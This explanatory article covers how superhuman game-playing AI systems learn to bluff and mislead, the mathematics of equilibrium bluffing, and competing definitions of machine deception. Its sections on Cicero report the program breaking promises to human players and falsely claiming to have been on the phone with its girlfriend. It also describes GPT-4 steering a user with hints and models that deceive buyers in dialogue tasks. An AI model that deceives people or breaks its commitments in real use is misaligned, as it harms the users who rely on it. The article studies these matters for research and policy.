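# Deception and unexpected strategies in superhuman game-playing AI

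## How game-playing systems learn to win

Researchers have tested artificial intelligence on games since the field began, and over the past decade programs have overtaken the best human players at several of the hardest ones. Some of these games reward a player for misleading the others. Pluribus, a poker program from 2019, bets heavily on weak hands when doing so is profitable. Carnegie Mellon University, which created it with Facebook, published footage of one "massive bluff" that beat professional players. Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, exchanged thousands of messages with human players in 2022 and sometimes broke its promises to them.

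Deceptive or unexpected moves may be only good play, or they may be a warning about similar systems used outside games. The people who build these programs have wider uses in mind. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) lists negotiation, finance, cybersecurity and military applications among the settings that share poker's central difficulty, hidden information. But how a program behaves in a game does not settle how it, or a similar system, would behave elsewhere. Much depends on how the program learned to play as it does.

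### Policy, reward and self-play

A game-playing program needs a rule, called a policy, for choosing an action in every situation that can come up. The policy is usually a neural network, though in poker it is often a large table, and it normally gives a probability for each available action rather than a single choice. Instead of writing the policy by hand, researchers use training to adjust it so that it earns a higher score, called the reward. In most of these games, the reward is very coarse. For example, Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no reward before the game ended.

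Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how they got from there to a strong player. They began by training a policy network to predict the moves of human experts, using 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it picked the human's move 57% of the time. A copy of that network then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. For each move, the training procedure shifted the network's parameters, ρ, in proportion to

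z × ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

where p(a|s) is the probability that the policy gave to move a in position s, and z is the final result, +1 or −1. In words: every move in a won game becomes a little more probable, and every move in a lost game a little less. A pointless move in a won game gets the same credit as a brilliant one, but over enough games the useful moves turn up more often on the winning side. The improved policy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

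In self-play, a system improves by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. The reward has no term for honesty, bluffing or any style of play. If a bluff raises the win rate, training reinforces it like any other useful move.

Go programs can learn to win without human examples. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, lists AlphaGo Zero as a successor to AlphaGo that learned from scratch, and describes self-play as faster than starting from grandmasters' games. Learning without human examples was harder in StarCraft II, a real-time war game. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, point out that a policy which has learned to fight with ground units does worse at first whenever it tries aircraft, so unguided exploration is very unlikely to reach the point where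 aircraft become useful. They therefore started their program, AlphaStar, from recordings of human games.

Another problem for self-play in StarCraft is that strategy A may beat B, and B beat C, while C beats A. A system that always trains against its latest version can therefore keep cycling through the same strategies. To address this, the AlphaStar team built up a league of almost 900 saved players over 44 days, including "exploiter" agents that trained only to find weaknesses in the others.

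### Looking ahead

A trained policy can play on its own, but many of the strongest programs also search, which means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing. Go has about 250 legal moves per position and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every line. AlphaGo's policy network narrows the choice to plausible moves. To judge a position, the program combines a separate value network's prediction of who will win with the result of one quick game played from there to the end by a faster, less accurate policy. At each step of a simulated line, the program picks the move with the highest estimated value plus a bonus. The bonus is large for moves that the policy rates as likely and shrinks as the search returns to them. After many simulations, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

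This works because Go is a game of full information, in which both players see the whole position. In poker, players cannot see each other's cards. Facts about the state of the game that some players cannot see are called hidden information, and they change what good play is.

### Why a good player must sometimes act at random

In rock-paper-scissors, two players choose without seeing each other's choice, and the winner takes a point from the loser. The game is zero-sum because whatever one player gains, the other loses. Suppose one player picks rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. An opponent who always plays paper earns r − s points per round on average, since paper beats rock and loses to scissors. Always playing rock earns s − p, and always playing scissors earns p − r. These three figures add up to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one is positive and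 the opponent can profit. They are all zero only when r = p = s = 1/3.

When both players randomise evenly, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If one player departs from even odds, the other can exploit the pattern.

Brown and Sandholm (2019), in their paper on Pluribus, use rock-paper-scissors to show how the kind of search that AlphaGo uses can fail. In their example, one player chooses first, in secret. If the search assumes that the opponent will play each move with equal probability, then rock, paper and scissors all have an expected value of zero, and the search may choose rock every time. The opponent can then switch to paper, which lowers the value of rock to −1. The value of a move therefore depends on how often the player makes it. Similarly, a poker player who bets large only with the best possible hands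 earns little from those bets, because everyone else folds. Poker programs bluff because their calculations account for this.

Games also differ in how much information they hide. In Texas hold'em, a player can hold 1,326 different hands. In Stratego, a board game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the enemy flag, there are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, according to Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. That was too many for the search methods of 2022. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, built their program, DeepNash, without search or an explicit estimate of what the opponent's pieces are. Because ordinary self-play tends to circle around an equilibrium, they added a penalty for straying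 from a reference policy, trained until play settled, made the settled policy the new reference and repeated. This process provably reaches an equilibrium in simple games. In Stratego, measuring how far DeepNash is from equilibrium takes too much computation, so the evidence for the method there is mostly the program's results.

### Games where cooperation pays

If the rules of a two-player zero-sum game favour neither side, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee does not extend far beyond such games. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many of them, and players who each work one out separately will probably not pick the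 same one.

Six-player poker falls outside the guarantee too, yet Pluribus wins at it. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that this may be because poker gives players few chances to cooperate. Players have many more in Diplomacy, where seven of them compete for supply centres on a map. Before each turn they talk in private pairs and make non-binding promises, then all move at once. Units can support another player's units, so a player without allies makes little progress. A program that has practised only with copies of itself may learn conventions that no human shares. One self-play algorithm that was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy without talk did poorly in games with several humans. The Meta team therefore used records of human games to train Cicero and penalised it during self-play for drifting too far from human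 behaviour.

### What "superhuman" means for each system

The table lists the main results by the year each system played its human opponents. Poker researchers measure winnings in big blinds (a forced opening bet) per thousand hands, abbreviated mbb/game.

| System | Game | Year | What is hidden | Do players talk? | Training method | Result against humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Go | 2016 | Nothing | No | Human games, then self-play; search during play | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
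| Libratus | Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em | 2017 | Opponent's cards | No | Self-play without human data; search during play | Beat four specialists by 147 mbb/game over 120,000 hands |
| Pluribus | Six-player no-limit Texas hold'em | 2019 | Opponents' cards | No | Self-play without human data; search during play | Beat professionals by 48 mbb/game over 10,000 hands |
| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | 2019 | Enemy units out of sight | No | Human games, then league self-play | Rated above 99.8% of ranked players |
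| DeepNash | Stratego | 2022 | Types of the opponent's pieces | No | Self-play without human data or search | Won 42 of 50 ranked games; third on the Gravon site |
| Cicero | Diplomacy | 2022 | Other players' private talks; orders until all move | Yes | Human games and messages, plus self-play held close to human play; planning during play | Top 10% of players with more than one game |

AlphaGo has the clearest claim to superhuman play. Fortune (2016) reported that it beat a world champion at the full game of Go, four games to one, and a University of Alberta timeline lists a 3–0 win over Ke Jie in 2017.

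Luck decides any single poker hand, so calling a poker program superhuman is a claim about its average result over thousands of hands. Libratus beat its four opponents both as a group and individually. The evidence for Pluribus is weaker. It won its main match by 48 mbb/game, with a standard error of 25, and Brown and Sandholm could not establish a reliable figure for any individual professional. In a second test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The program won by 32 mbb/game overall, but only one of the two individual losses was statistically significant. The main match did favor the professionals in one respect, because they had 12 days to look for weaknesses in Pluribus, which never adapted to its opponents.

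AlphaStar's rating placed it in Grandmaster, the top league, but did not establish that it could beat the best human players. It played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions did not directly measure how well it would do against people who could play it repeatedly and study it. Brown and Sandholm noted in mid-2019 that humans had learned to beat the StarCraft II and Dota 2 programs of the time after gaining experience against them.

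Perolat and colleagues claimed only "human expert" level for DeepNash, which was not superhuman. The first superhuman result in Stratego came in 2025, when a program called Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

Cicero's original result is much weaker than AlphaGo's. It played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation rounds, scored 25.8% on average against 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. Cicero played well against the league's entrants, but the league was not a match against the world's best players, and the paper's title describes its play only as "human-level".

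Training a program to superhuman level in games with hidden information has become cheap. Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars to train. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for Generals.io, an online war game with hidden information, that took seven days to train on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

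### What makes these systems narrow

A narrow system can act in only one kind of task because of how its makers built it. DeepNash takes in a single block of numbers that encodes the Stratego board, what each side has revealed and the last 40 moves, so it cannot read a contract or a news story. It outputs probabilities over Stratego moves, and its only measure of success in training is the result of the game. Pluribus, likewise, considers between one and 14 bet sizes at each decision. A narrow system can still have many options. AlphaStar chooses among several hundred types of action, and counting the choices of which units act and where, it has about 10^26 possible StarCraft commands at each step.

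Cicero fits the description less well. It chooses its moves from the fixed list of legal orders, but its messages come from a language model with 2.7 billion parameters that was trained on internet text before any Diplomacy data. Its developers kept the messages relevant to the game by training the model further on players' conversations, adding a planning module that supplies the moves each message should reflect, and applying a set of filters.

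The learning methods transfer to new games much better than the programs do. *Learning to Play* lists AlphaZero as a single design that covers Go, chess and shogi, and Sokota and colleagues used the techniques behind Ataraxos to build programs for Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and for the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*. Their method needs a fast, accurate simulator of the new task and new training, and the resulting program is as narrow as the old one. The distinction between methods and programs matters for policy because some proposals to restrict AI would exempt narrow systems.

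A language model, a general system trained on text, can also play a game if someone describes the rules and asks for a move. The same network answers letters and writes code, so a habit it picked up in a game could appear in those tasks too.

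## What counts as deception by a machine

Poker programs learn to bluff because bluffs earn money. Some researchers call this deception, while others object that a machine without intentions can only seem to deceive. Many do not formally define the term. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) report that 39% of the 18 papers they reviewed on deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition.

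### Definitions based on effects

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" for the sake of some result other than truth. To qualify, a program must regularly cause false beliefs in others, and must do so because it leads to some other result, such as winning. The program need not believe or want anything. Park and colleagues are mainly concerned with risk, and they think the useful question is whether people would call the same pattern deceptive in a human.

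In an appendix to their paper, Park and colleagues answer the objection that machines have no minds to deceive with. Many philosophers are functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, whether the system is made of neurons or silicon. On one version of this view, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and Park and colleagues think there are good arguments that some AI systems already qualify. A stricter version, which they take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, also requires internal representations that have meaning and cause behaviour. They leave open whether AI systems have those. Other critics say that a language model is playing roles, or predicting words without understanding them. Park and colleagues reply that a role can be deceptive, and that only some predicted words leave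 people with false beliefs. They intend their definition to work whichever theory is right.

The drawback of Park and colleagues' definition is its breadth. It also covers language models that repeat common misconceptions because they learned to imitate human writing, which most people would call a mistake rather than deception.

Researchers can measure how a machine affects someone's beliefs without determining what it intended. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had language models talk to each other in tasks such as selling a house, where the seller knew the true features and the buyer did not. After each of the seller's messages, a language model estimated what the buyer now believed about each feature, and the researchers calculated how far those beliefs were from the truth. This score matched human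 judgments of deceptiveness better than the existing measures they tried, including a count of false statements. But the buyer was naive by design and had no instruction to suspect the seller, whereas poker players suspect everybody.

Suppose a player gets strong and weak hands equally often, always bets on the strong ones, and bets on one weak hand in three. In six typical hands, the player bets four times, three of them on strong hands. An opponent who knows all this will infer from a bet that the hand has a 75% chance of being strong, which is correct over many hands. A bet on a weak hand may not give this opponent a false belief, so it is hard to say whether Park and colleagues' definition applies.

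The economist Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, gives a definition that does cover the case. A sender deceives when a message or action, by the sender's own model of the audience, leaves the audience with beliefs further from the truth than another available choice would have. In the example, the player always bets on strong hands, so declining to bet would have revealed the weak hand for certain. The bet instead leaves the opponent 75% confident of something untrue. Sobel concludes that deception is possible even in equilibrium, and that it is typical of zero-sum games in which a player with private information randomises and the other player sees the action.

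One could answer that if everyone knows how often large bets are bluffs, a large bet just means "strong three times in four", which is true. The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* discusses a similar puzzle about predators that copy the mating flashes of their prey. The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis agree that the predator's signal seems deceptive but deny that it is. That keeps the formal definition tidy, but the predator still eats because the prey cannot tell the two kinds of flash apart. A bluff works for much the same reason.

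### Definitions that require intent

In ordinary speech, deceiving someone usually means misleading them on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) points out that the dictionary definition, "to cause to believe what is false", would include a white object that looks red in a certain light. Under the narrower traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The philosopher Thomas Carson relaxes the last condition, so that the deceiver only has to lack the belief that the thing is true. Under his definition, someone who has no idea whether a bridge is safe, but persuades a traveller that it is, deceives the traveller if the bridge is dangerous.

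Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan gave a much broader account of deception in their 1977 article *The Intent to Deceive*. On their account, a person can deceive another by causing them to gain a false belief, keep a false belief, lose a true one or fail to acquire a true one. Allowing any of these to happen also counts, and the deception need not be intentional, despite the article's title. Intent matters more in their account of lying, which they treat as a breach of faith.

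### A formal test of intent

Applying the traditional definition to a program requires a way to decide what the program intends. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been certain to bring about the same outcome.

In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want the fire, so he intended to collect the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would want the fire just as much, so the car's destruction was a side effect, even though he foresaw it.

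The full test adds two refinements:

- **Several reasons at once.** Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, and no single reason would be enough. The test therefore allows a set of outcomes, provided that no smaller part of the set would do. This excludes side effects such as the charity's newsletter.
- **Luck.** A spy sends false signals to lure submarines into a minefield. If one submarine misses the signal and heads there at random, the spy did not intentionally cause that. The test therefore fixes an outcome only in the circumstances where the agent's choice made the difference.

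Write π for the policy that the agent follows and π̂ for an alternative. The main condition is then

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as π would have made it]

where U is the agent's score, E means the expected value, and Y is the set of outcomes under test.

To apply the condition to a bluff, suppose a poker program holds a hopeless hand with 100 chips in the pot. A large bet convinces the opponent that the hand is strong, so the opponent folds and the program gains 100. A small bet of 20 would not convince the opponent, and the program would lose those 20 chips. If the opponent were certain to believe the hand was strong anyway, the small bet would also win the 100 chips. The condition is then 100 ≤ 100, which is true, so the program intended the false belief. Suppose the large bet also made the spectators gasp. If they were certain to gasp anyway, the small bet would still lose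 20. The condition is then 100 ≤ −20, which is false, so the gasp was a side effect.

This calculation requires knowing the agent's goals and how it represents the world, which is hard to work out from a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, which changes the environment so that the outcome is certain and checks whether the agent acts differently. They apply it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of one trained program, it still went on to the end, so it did not intend to get the coin. A program that had trained with coins in many places did change its route. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent always adapts optimally and changes its policy only for a strictly better score.

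The behavioural test for intent can give two answers for a poker program. A finished policy stored as a table takes cards and bets as input, but not what the opponent believes. If an experimenter fixed that belief, the table would bet as before, so the test would detect no intent. But if the program were retrained in the altered game, the large bluffs should disappear, because small ones would now win as much at less risk. The ability to adapt, which Ward and colleagues treat as the mark of an agent, would then belong to the training process and not to the finished player. A program that searches during play falls in between, since its calculations could respond if someone built the change into its model of the game.

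Language models can adapt to what a user says. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana first, but continued if the user mentioned an apple.

The test can also give the wrong result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the change implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the user named C-4. Or the name may have made it switch from being helpful to being harmless, in which case the test's result might be right. Intent is hard to isolate this way because a small change to a prompt can have other effects besides fixing one outcome.

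### Lies, bluffs, feints and broken commitments

Lying is narrower than deceiving. On the traditional definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to get another person to believe it. It is still a lie if nobody believes it, whereas deception has to succeed. Chisholm and Feehan add that the speaker must think the listener has good reason to take the statement as sincere. Sobel drops the requirement of intent and counts as a lie any message whose accepted meaning the sender believes to be false. All of these accounts require a statement, in words or in signs with an agreed meaning. Poker players have not agreed that a bet means "my hand is strong", so Pluribus's bluffs cannot be lies.

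A person can also mislead by saying something true, which philosophers call paltering. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers truthfully that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, but she went out with him the night before.

Players can bluff and feint without using words. A bluff is an action, such as a large bet on a weak hand, that benefits the player when others take it as a sign of strength. A feint is a visible move that draws an opponent's forces or attention away from the real plan. Sobel uses "bluff" more broadly, for any message or action that deceives to the sender's benefit, which would include feints.

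Concealment is less clearly deceptive. Chisholm and Feehan count it as deception, but critics reply that someone who never learns a fact is ignorant rather than mistaken. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* gives a middle position, that deliberately withholding information is deception only if it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion. Keeping one's cards face down would not normally qualify, because every player knows that the others are hiding something.

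A commitment is broken when the speaker's later action does not match a stated promise, whatever the reason, so a broken commitment may have been sincere. Park and colleagues therefore separate two requirements of an honest commitment: the speaker must be sincere when making it and must then keep it. It can be hard for an observer to tell which requirement was not met, and much of the dispute about Cicero's promises is over this question.

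### Four invented programs

The table applies the definitions to four simple programs. The broad sense comes from Chisholm and Feehan, the behavioural sense from Park and colleagues, and the game-theoretic sense from Sobel. For the intentional sense, the table uses the traditional definition and applies Ward and colleagues' test to determine what the program intends.

| Program | Broad sense | Behavioural sense | Game-theoretic sense | Intentional sense | Is it a lie? |
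|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bets at random | Yes, if an opponent misreads a bet | No | No | No | No |
| Bets big on weak hands because that scored well | Yes, if an opponent misreads a bet | Yes, against opponents who regularly misread it | Yes, if it has a model of how opponents read its bets | Unclear: depends on whether training counts as part of the agent | No |
| Promises sincerely, then changes its plan | Yes, if the other player still relies on the promise | Only if this happens regularly and the gain explains it | Not at first; yes if it could give a warning and does not | Not at first; yes if it stays silent to keep the other player's trust | No |
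| Promises while already planning the opposite | Yes, if the other player believes it | Yes, if this is a regular pattern | Yes, if it expects the other player to believe it | Yes, if it chose the promise in order to mislead and succeeded | Yes, if it chose the promise in order to mislead |

An opponent's false belief alone is weak evidence that a program is deceptive. If a program bets at random, its bets carry no information about its hand. An opponent who takes them as a sign of a strong hand is mistaken, but the program neither exploits the mistake nor depends on it.

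The definitions disagree most about changes of plan. A program might make only promises that match its plan at the time, then change the plan whenever betrayal would help it win. Its allies would repeatedly be wrong about what it will do, because it gains from betraying them. This is deception in the behavioural sense but not on the traditional definition, since each promise was sincere when sent. The pattern of betrayal should matter to an ally deciding whether to leave a border unguarded, but predicting how the program would behave with a different objective also requires knowing the mechanism behind it.

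Even a program that promises the opposite of its plan may lack intent to deceive. Suppose one component plans the moves and another writes the messages by imitating what human players usually write in that position. The promise would then be the same whatever the plan was, and whether or not anyone believed it. The evidence of intent would be better if the program offered protection only when it needed a neighbour to be undefended, and stopped once the neighbour had no defences left.

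### Whether the rules of a game excuse deception

Albert Carr's 1968 *Harvard Business Review* article *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* used poker to defend bluffing in business. Carr argued that business is a game whose ethics differ from those of private life, and that bluffing within its rules reflects no worse on an executive than on a poker player. Everyone at a poker table chooses to play knowing that the others may bluff.

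Some philosophers have built this kind of consent into the definition of lying. The jurist Hugo Grotius held that a lie violates the listener's right to judge freely, and that a listener who has agreed to hear untruths has given up that right. Carson reaches a similar result by requiring the liar to guarantee, at least implicitly, that the statement is true. When two negotiators each know that the other routinely misstates their limits, "that is the highest I can go" carries no guarantee and so is not a lie.

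One reply is that consent can make a deception acceptable, but it is still a deception. Critics of Grotius's approach point out that it is surely possible to lie to a would-be murderer, whether or not one should. Similarly, a bluff that the rules allow still works by misleading someone. The philosopher Roy Sorensen goes further and counts some negotiators' falsehoods as bald-faced lies even when they fool nobody.

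A more practical weakness of Carr's comparison is that poker players know the rules, choose to play and can leave, whereas a customer or employee who loses out through a company's bluff may have had no such choice. Consent is therefore a good defence of bluffing at a poker table but a much weaker one of similar conduct elsewhere.

Diplomacy is a harder case than poker. Its players accept that promises are not binding, but unlike Carson's negotiators, they give each other's claims some credit. A player who trusted nobody could hardly form the alliances that the game requires. A promise in Diplomacy therefore invites trust, even though the player who receives it has agreed in advance that it may be broken. Breaking it may be fair play, but it is deception if the promise was insincere.

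People who play poker accept that others may mislead them about the cards, but not necessarily about who or what they are playing. AlphaStar, for example, played under anonymous accounts. According to Park and colleagues, Cicero told a player after an outage that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Diplomacy's rules about non-binding promises do not obviously cover that. The distinction matters most when money is at stake, because someone may be happy to face bluffs from other amateurs and still refuse to bet against a program that beats professionals.

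When a program merely plays under an account that looks human, the people who set it up are the most plausible deceivers. They have intentions in the ordinary sense, and they knowingly let opponents go on believing that they are playing a person. They may have a sound experimental reason, since people may play differently if they know their opponent is a machine. Park and colleagues propose "bot-or-not" laws, which would require AI systems and their outputs to be clearly distinguishable from humans and their outputs.

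Consent to a game may not cover harm outside it. Starace and colleagues propose grading research on deceptive AI by the harm it could enable. Their lowest level includes tutorials that reveal the trick immediately, and the next covers longer deception in settings with clear limits or consent. They warn about game characters that win a player's trust and then draw out personal information, or that manipulate players' purchases in games that use real money. The European Union's AI Act prohibits marketing or deploying systems that use deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, though it exempts research before a product reaches the market. A game character that tricked a player into handing over their savings might meet that standard, but a bluff for play chips probably would not.

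## Bluffing in poker and Stratego

Poker programs bluff without relying on nerve or reading faces, because bluffing is mathematically advantageous when cards are hidden. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern analysed several simplified forms of poker in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the founding book of game theory, and found that optimal play includes bluffing. *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, by Ferguson and Ferguson, traces this kind of model to von Neumann and the French mathematician Émile Borel, who discussed a similar game in 1938.

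### Kuhn poker

The easiest version to check by hand uses three cards. The mathematician Harold Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, solved it completely in 1950.

Two players each put one chip, the ante, into the pot and draw a card from a deck that holds only a jack, a queen and a king. The first player either bets one more chip or passes. If the first player bets, the second either calls by adding a chip or folds and gives up the pot. If the first player passes, the second may bet, and the first must then call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

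Some of the choices are easy. Nobody should fold a king or call with a jack, and betting a queen achieves little, because a jack will fold and a king will call. Kuhn found these equilibrium probabilities for the rest:

| Player | Choice | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First | Open with a bet on the jack | a, anywhere from 0 to 1/3 |
| First | Open with a bet on the king | 3a |
| First | Pass with the queen, then call a bet | a + 1/3 |
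| Second | Bet the jack after a pass | 1/3 |
| Second | Call a bet with the queen | 1/3 |

With these strategies, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, which Kuhn thinks is plausibly due to having to act first.

If the first player bets at all, they bet with a king three times as often as with a jack, so one bet in four is a bluff. When the second player holds the queen and faces a bet, calling costs one chip and wins three if the first player has the jack. Over four such bets, the caller wins three chips once and loses one chip three times, which breaks even, the same as folding. If the first player bluffed less often, the second player could fold every queen, and the first player's kings would win only the ante. Bluffing more often would let the second player call with every queen and profit from the jacks.

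The second player protects against bluffs in the same way, by calling a bet with a queen one time in three. A first player who passes with a jack always loses the one-chip ante. Betting with a jack loses two chips against a king. Against a queen, it loses two chips a third of the time and otherwise wins one, which averages zero. The second player is equally likely to hold a king or a queen, so the bluff loses one chip on average, the same as passing.

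Against a good opponent, bluffing with the jack increases what the first player earns with the king, but earns nothing extra with the jack itself. If the first player bet every king and never a jack, the second player could safely fold every queen. Each king would then earn 1 chip on average instead of 7/6, and the first player's average loss per hand would double from 1/18 to 1/9, even if the first player played the queen perfectly.

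In equilibrium, the first player can avoid bluffing only by also never opening with a bet on the king. Kuhn calls passing with a king "underbidding", and all of the first player's equilibrium strategies except the most extreme ones combine underbidding with bluffing. The second player has only one equilibrium strategy, which includes betting with a jack one-third of the time after the first player passes.

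Hidden cards alone do not guarantee bluffing, however. Kuhn also varied the bet size and found that equilibrium play no longer needs bluffs once the bet reaches twice the ante. When the second player bluffs with a jack, they gain two antes compared with passing if the opponent folds a queen, but lose the whole bet if the opponent calls with a king. The bluff therefore cannot make a profit when the bet is at least two antes.

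### How often to bluff

The one-in-four figure is a case of a more general rule. Suppose the pot holds P chips, one player bets B, and the other has a hand that beats a bluff and nothing else. If a fraction x of such bets are bluffs, calling earns on average

x(P + B) − (1 − x)B

because the caller wins the pot and the bet when the bettor is bluffing, and loses a call of size B otherwise. Folding earns zero. Setting the two equal gives

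x = B / (P + 2B)

In Kuhn poker, the antes make a pot of P = 2 and the bet is B = 1, so x = 1/4. If the bet is the size of the pot, one in three bets can be a bluff. If it is twice the pot, two in five can be. Larger bets can include more bluffs because the caller has to risk more to win the same pot, but the share of bluffs never reaches one half.

At this rate the caller does equally well on average by calling or folding, so knowing exactly how often the bettor bluffs doesn't help. The player in the earlier example who bet every strong hand and one weak hand in three followed the rule for a half-pot bet.

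A similar calculation gives how often the opponent should call. A bluff wins P when the opponent folds and loses B when the opponent calls, so it breaks even if the opponent calls P/(P + B) of the time. In Kuhn poker that is two thirds. The second player calls this often when the first player bluffs with a jack, by always calling with a king and calling with a queen a third of the time.

The formula assumes that this is the last bet and that the bettor has either a certain winner or nothing. Full Texas hold'em has several rounds of betting, and later cards may turn a weak hand into a strong one, so programs for the full game have to find their bluffing rates by computation.

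### How a program finds the bluff

The usual algorithm is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). Brown and Sandholm's 2019 paper on Pluribus, *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, reports that every competitive Texas hold'em program of at least the previous six years had used some form of it. A program called Cepheus used a variant, CFR+, to solve two-player limit hold'em, in which the bet sizes are fixed (*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

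In this setting, the regret for an action is the payoff it would have earned minus the payoff the player got, with the opponent's choice held fixed. A procedure called regret matching keeps a running total of regret for each action and picks actions with probabilities proportional to their positive totals.

Neller and Lanctot (2013) work through two rounds of rock-paper-scissors in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*. The table adds a third round, in which the opponent plays scissors.

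| Round | Player | Opponent | Regret for rock, paper, scissors | Running total | Next probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors | 2, 0, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The probabilities are even after three rounds only by coincidence, and the next loss will change them. Neller and Lanctot explain that the strategy is erratic in any single round but its average over all rounds stabilizes. If both players in a two-player zero-sum game use regret matching, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. Regret matching is useful for training a program against itself, but it works poorly against a live opponent who knows about it, because that opponent can calculate the same regret totals and exploit them.

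CFR runs regret matching separately at every decision point in a game. A decision point consists of what the player can see, which in poker means the player's own cards, any shared cards and the betting so far. In self-play, the program has both sides' strategies, so it can calculate what other actions would have earned.

Bluffing appears in Kuhn poker within a single round of this process if both players start by taking each available action half the time and the program averages over all the deals.

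When the first player bets a jack, the opponent folds half the time, which wins one chip, and calls half the time, which loses two, for an average of −0.5. When the first player passes with the jack, the opponent passes half the time, and the first player loses one chip. Otherwise the opponent bets, and the first player, still acting at random, folds or calls, for an average loss of 1.5. Passing therefore averages −1.25. The random strategy averages −0.875, so betting has a regret of +0.375 and passing has −0.375. Because only positive regrets count, the program bets the jack every time in the second round.

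The second player's strategy has changed too. In the first round, half the bets it faced when holding a queen were made with jacks, so calling broke even while folding lost the ante. In the second round, the second player always calls with a queen or king, so betting the jack loses two chips, while passing would have lost only one. That adds 1 to the regret for passing, bringing its total to 0.625, against 0.375 for betting. In the third round, the program therefore bets the jack 37.5% of the time.

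As training continues, the two strategies keep adjusting to each other, and their averages approach one of Kuhn's equilibria. The programmer supplies the rules and the payoffs. Bluffing first appears because random opponents sometimes fold better hands, and later rounds correct how often the strategies bluff.

### Libratus

Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, far too many for a program to visit them all. To build Libratus, Brown and Sandholm first ran a version of CFR on a simplified game that treats a $101 bet like a $100 bet and groups similar hands together. For the last betting round, they sorted 2.4 billion possible hands into 1.25 million groups. This produced a complete but coarse strategy, which they call the blueprint. From the third of the four betting rounds onward, Libratus computed a finer strategy while playing the hand.

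Bluffing makes this second step difficult. The right number of bluffs at one point depends on which strong hands the player would have reached that point with, and that depends on play in other parts of the game. Libratus therefore solves the rest of the hand as if the opponent, with any cards they might hold, could either play on or take roughly what those cards would have earned under the blueprint. The new strategy has to leave the opponent no better off playing on than taking that payoff.

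Brown and Sandholm tested this safeguard on smaller poker games, where they could calculate how much a perfect opponent would win. In one of these games, the blueprint alone lost 41 mbb/game to such an opponent. Solving later rounds with the safeguard cut that loss to 10, while solving them without it raised it to 397.

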